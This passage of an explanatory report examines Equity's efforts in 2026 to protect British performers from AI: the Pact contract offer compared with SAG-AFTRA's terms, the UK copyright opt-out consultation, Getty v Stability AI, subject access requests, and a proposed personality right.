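The Pact offer and the American rules look similar on security, and they may also match on replicas made without a scan. Producers can build these replicas from existing footage, so a rule that applied only to scans would not cover them. The reports describe the British consent requirement as covering an actor's digital replica, and they do not limit it to replicas made from a scan. Wiggin describes a specific American requirement for consent to dubbing, but no report of the Pact offer mentions an equivalent. A general rule on replicas might cover dubbing too, but performers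 would depend on how that rule was interpreted.

The American contract appears stronger on synthetic performers. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) describes a test under which a producer must show that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value", with arbitration for disputes. Almost any synthetic performer would pass if saving an actor's wages were enough, but few would if the producer had to show that the character did something a human could not. Even so, a test that an arbitrator can apply is more useful to the union than a general promise to prioritise people.

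SAG-AFTRA made concessions to get its contract. As RedShark News points out, it cannot strike over AI until 2030. The contract lasts four years instead of the usual three because the studios wanted stability. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the union agreed only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile. Equity's proposed term is a year shorter, which is an advantage when AI is changing so fast. Equity could negotiate again for 2030, around when the American contract ends.

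The known terms do not support Fleming's claim. The Pact offer seems to meet much of the American standard, but no reported term is clearly better, except perhaps the limit on using replicas during strikes. If he meant only the British business, he has a stronger case, because the existing Pact agreement has no AI terms at all, though the Welsh agreement may give performers more protection against AI training.

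A training clause could have stopped producers from handing over their archives, but it would not have bound AI developers who copy performances from the internet, because they have no agreement with Equity. The union needs legal protection against those developers. On the day the Pact ballot closed, it was pressing ministers for new rights in an open letter whose signatories included Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, according to The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026).

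## Using and changing the law

Equity's agreements with producers do not bind AI developers or a stranger who puts an actor's face on a pornographic video. Under Fleming, the union has therefore also turned to copyright and data protection law and asked ministers for a new right over a person's likeness.

### The opt-out exception

Training an AI model involves copying the works used to train it, and copyright lets the owner of a work control copying. UK law allows researchers to copy works for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial purposes. A company that trains a commercial model in the UK therefore generally needs permission.

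Keir Starmer's government proposed to change this in a consultation that opened in December 2024. Its preferred option would have let developers copy any work they had lawful access to, even for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder had objected in advance. In return, developers would have had to disclose more about their training material. Ministers presented this as a compromise that would give creators control and developers legal certainty.

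Fleming said the exception would "legalise theft". He believed that developers were already taking performers' work unlawfully, and the exception would have made the same copying lawful unless the copyright owner opted out. Actors rarely own the copyright in the episodes they appear in, so the broadcaster or producer would probably have made that decision.

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that most respondents rejected the exception. Many used template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated, so the total is a better measure of how well the creative industries organised than of public opinion. Some people in the AI and research sectors also objected to the plan, because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries and would not make Britain competitive.

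The government dropped its preference on 18 March 2026, the day it published the report. In a written statement to Parliament, Liz Kendall (2026), then technology secretary, said ministers had listened and "no longer have a preferred option". Fleming can claim only part of the credit, because musicians, authors and newspapers had also fought the exception.

The withdrawal left the existing law in place, but the government neither ruled out a future exception nor committed to the tougher rules that many creators wanted. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had passed 10,000 signatures by August, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose which copyrighted works they train on. The government replied that it was still considering what greater transparency could achieve, and that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes would be workable.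 The delay harms performers because most of them cannot find out whether a developer used their work without disclosure.

### Have developers broken the law?

No UK court has decided whether training a commercial AI model on copyrighted work without permission is lawful. *Getty Images v Stability AI* came closest. Getty, a photo agency, alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped that part of its claim because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

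Getty continued with a second argument, that the trained model was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs, which UK law forbids importing. In November 2025 the High Court disagreed. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she found that this model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, and contained only the numerical settings that training had produced. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks that had appeared in some generated images. It also obtained permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

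The ruling creates a serious problem for performers whose work is copied abroad. UK copyright law does not cover that copying, and on the High Court's reasoning, the finished model is not an infringing copy when the developer offers it in Britain. The UK Government report predicts that most training will happen in the countries with the most permissive rules. Some respondents, it notes, wanted UK copyright law to apply to models trained overseas, which would close much of this gap.

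Fleming's claim that developers broke the law is therefore plausible for commercial training done in Britain without a licence, but nobody has proved it in court. His argument about training done elsewhere is mainly moral. A union leader can reasonably call taking work without consent or payment "theft", but that is not what UK judges have found.

### Asking companies what they hold

Getty, with its lawyers and a catalogue of its own photographs, could not show where the training had happened, and a single actor has much less chance of doing so. In October 2025 Fleming told the Guardian about a plan to get some of the evidence through data protection law. Equity would coordinate large numbers of subject access requests, in which people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. He hoped the burden of answering them would push technology companies and producers towards collective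 deals.

Anyone can make such a request, normally for free. A recording of a face or voice counts as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. The company usually has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. It must say whether it holds the person's data, provide a copy, and explain why it has the data, where it came from and who has received it. It can refuse a request that is clearly unfounded or excessive. A person who gets no proper answer can complain to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, or go to court.

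The requests would work best against producers. If a studio scanned an actor for a film in 2023, it would know the actor's name and should be able to find the scan. Its reply should therefore identify the effects company that built the replica and anyone else who received the file. If the recipients included an AI developer, Equity could use the reply in negotiations or in court.

Requests for data are harder to use against an AI developer, which may hold billions of clips with no performers' names attached. The law does not require a company to collect extra information just to work out who is in them, so the actor might have to supply photographs or a list of videos to search for. If the company found nothing, that would prove very little. Even if it confirmed that it had a recording, that would not show whether it had trained a model on the recording, or in which country.

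It is unclear how many members sent requests or what they learned, and the union's later complaints give no sign of a breakthrough. In May 2026 Fleming was still complaining that data protection law gave unions no collective tool. That November, the union's petition on Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers* page described the enforcement of copyright and data protection law as "completely lacking".

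Performers can also ask a company to erase their data, as Lewis Silkin pointed out when Equity published its AI toolkit. The toolkit includes a template letter for getting content taken down. Erasure could be valuable if a producer is keeping an old scan. It is less useful once a developer has trained a model on a recording, because deleting the recording does not remove what the model has learned from it.

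### The missing right to a likeness

UK law gives people no general right to control their own image. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes John Enser, a media lawyer at the firm CMS, as saying that performers have "no direct protections" against digital replicas. Enser said that someone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has probably infringed somebody's intellectual property. But the rights in the performance may belong to a third party, such as a film studio. The actor then has to rely on the studio to sue, and the studio may have no reason to, or may even have made the replica itself.

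Other laws cover parts of the problem. A famous actor can sue an advertiser who falsely implies an endorsement, but an unknown voice artist will struggle to show the commercial reputation this requires. It is already a crime to create or share fake intimate images of someone without their permission.

Equity proposes giving professional performers a property right in their likeness, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone would have the right to object to unauthorised digital replicas and to false attribution, where someone passes off words or actions as another person's. Both rights would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. The proposal goes well beyond the registered image rights that the union asked for in 2022, because nobody would have to register.

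Equity wants two kinds of right because performers and the public need different things. Most people only want to stop replicas of themselves, but a voice artist may be happy to allow one for a fee, and a property right makes that permission easy to sell. But a producer could demand the right as a condition of employment, just as producers already acquire the rights in performances. A performer on £15,000 a year would be no more able to refuse than before. Limiting licences to agreed uses and periods would help, but performers would still need a collective agreement to set a decent price and stop producers from demanding too much.

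The table shows how the proposal might change four cases.

| Case | Law in 2026 | Under Equity's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An advertiser clones a little-known voice artist | Uncertain, and another company may own the recording | The artist could object or charge for a licence |
| A stranger makes a sexual deepfake of a teacher | Already a crime | The teacher could also object under a right of their own |
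| A developer trains on old episodes, and the output resembles no one | Depends on where the training happened and who owns the episodes | No obvious change |
| A comedian makes an AI video mocking a minister | No general image right for the minister to use | Depends on whether the law exempts satire |

The third case, which Equity also failed to settle with Pact, is that of performers whose work goes into a model that never copies any of them recognisably. A right over replicas does not help them. A synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood could also remain lawful, unless a real person could show that the character was a replica of them.

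### The letter to Lisa Nandy

Fleming has increasingly argued for personality rights as a protection for everyone. At the Labour conference on 30 September 2026, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised to tackle abusive and non-consensual images. In a response that Equity (2026) published the same day, Fleming welcomed the pledge and called for personality rights. He said performers were especially exposed because recordings of their work are so widely available, but that "these risks are there for anyone".

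This is sensible politics, because ministers will find it easier to legislate for victims of sexual abuse than for actors who want better licensing terms. But it could also let the government satisfy Nandy's pledge and still disappoint the union. A law against abusive replicas could do nothing for the voice artist in the radio advert, because using a replica of someone's voice to sell car insurance isn't abusive in that sense.

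Equity's open letter to Nandy, published on 30 November, has the same weakness. It asks for rights that people can use to prevent "malicious digital replicas being made of us". Elsewhere it refers to "unauthorised and malicious" replicas, and Equity's full proposal plainly covers unauthorised replicas that do no other harm. But a minister who read only the letter could choose to interpret it as covering only malicious ones. The letter also accuses AI companies of "industrial-scale theft" of artistic works for training, but the rights it asks for would not stop that.

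Fleming and Lynda Rooke, Equity's president, head the list of signatories. Press coverage focused on a few dozen famous names, including Cate Blanchett, Olivia Colman and Judi Dench. Equity said more than 5,000 members had signed, and The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) included the stars in that figure. That would be about a tenth of the union, or roughly as many people as voted for Fleming in 2025.

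The number of members who signed may be a little lower, because Megaphone UK, the campaign site that hosted the letter, invited "members and supporters" to sign and its counter did not separate the two groups. The counter went from 10 signatures on 19 November to 5,000 on 25 November. Equity then asked the public to add their names. By the evening of 30 November, Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, put the total above 6,000.

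The letter overstates the gap in the law when it says there are "no protections in place", because the law bans fake intimate images. The government's March report said, more accurately, that existing protections do not cover every replica made without consent.

### Parody, free expression and scope

A right that covers mannerisms and movement could apply broadly. Impressionists, some of whom belong to Equity, make their living by imitating other people's mannerisms. The right would not cover live impressions because the proposal concerns digital replicas. It is less clear whether it would cover a filmed sketch in which software gives the comedian a minister's face, or a drama that uses AI to make an actor look like a real politician.

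The letter names politicians among the people who should have the right. They have good reason to want protection from fake speeches released just before an election. But they also have more reason than most people to suppress mockery, and the threat of a lawsuit can make a broadcaster drop a joke. UK copyright law already has an exception for parody, and the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on digital replicas, would exempt satire and news reporting. A British law could do the same. Courts would still have to decide difficult cases, such as a realistic fake that its maker calls satire only after voters have believed it.

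Other proposals also have problems with scope. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah set out a bill to ban "digital twins" made without explicit consent, which she planned to introduce on 9 September 2026. Her provisional definition covers deepfakes, but also the profiles that technology companies build from people's purchases and viewing habits to predict their behaviour. A law that broad would affect much of the advertising industry, and many more companies would oppose it. It could also protect some performers less than Equity would like, because Onwurah suggested an exemption for people who have died, which might exclude a case like the recreation of Peter Cushing.

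Enforcement would be difficult under any definition. A right to object is useful against a studio or an advertiser with an office in London, but its usefulness against an anonymous account abroad would depend largely on whether the law also required platforms to remove replicas of people who complained.

### The promised consultation

In March 2026 Kendall promised a consultation on digital replicas that summer, but it did not open. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote on 13 October to ask when it would (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because a reorganisation of government departments had left this unclear. She requested answers by 30 October.

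In response to the news of Equity's letter, Nandy's department said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", according to Inquisitr. Kendall had used the same phrase in March. The department said the consultation would begin before the end of the year, but had not announced its opening by early December.

In March the government committed to considering whether a personality right would be beneficial, but it has not promised to create one. It noted that respondents disagreed about what form new protections should take and whom they should cover. Fleming was confident in May that ministers meant to introduce the right, but nothing they had published went that far.

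The report on the copyright consultation came fifteen months after the consultation's launch and left the law on AI training unchanged. At the same pace, a consultation on replicas that opened in December 2026 would produce a report in March 2028, and ministers would still have to get a bill through Parliament.
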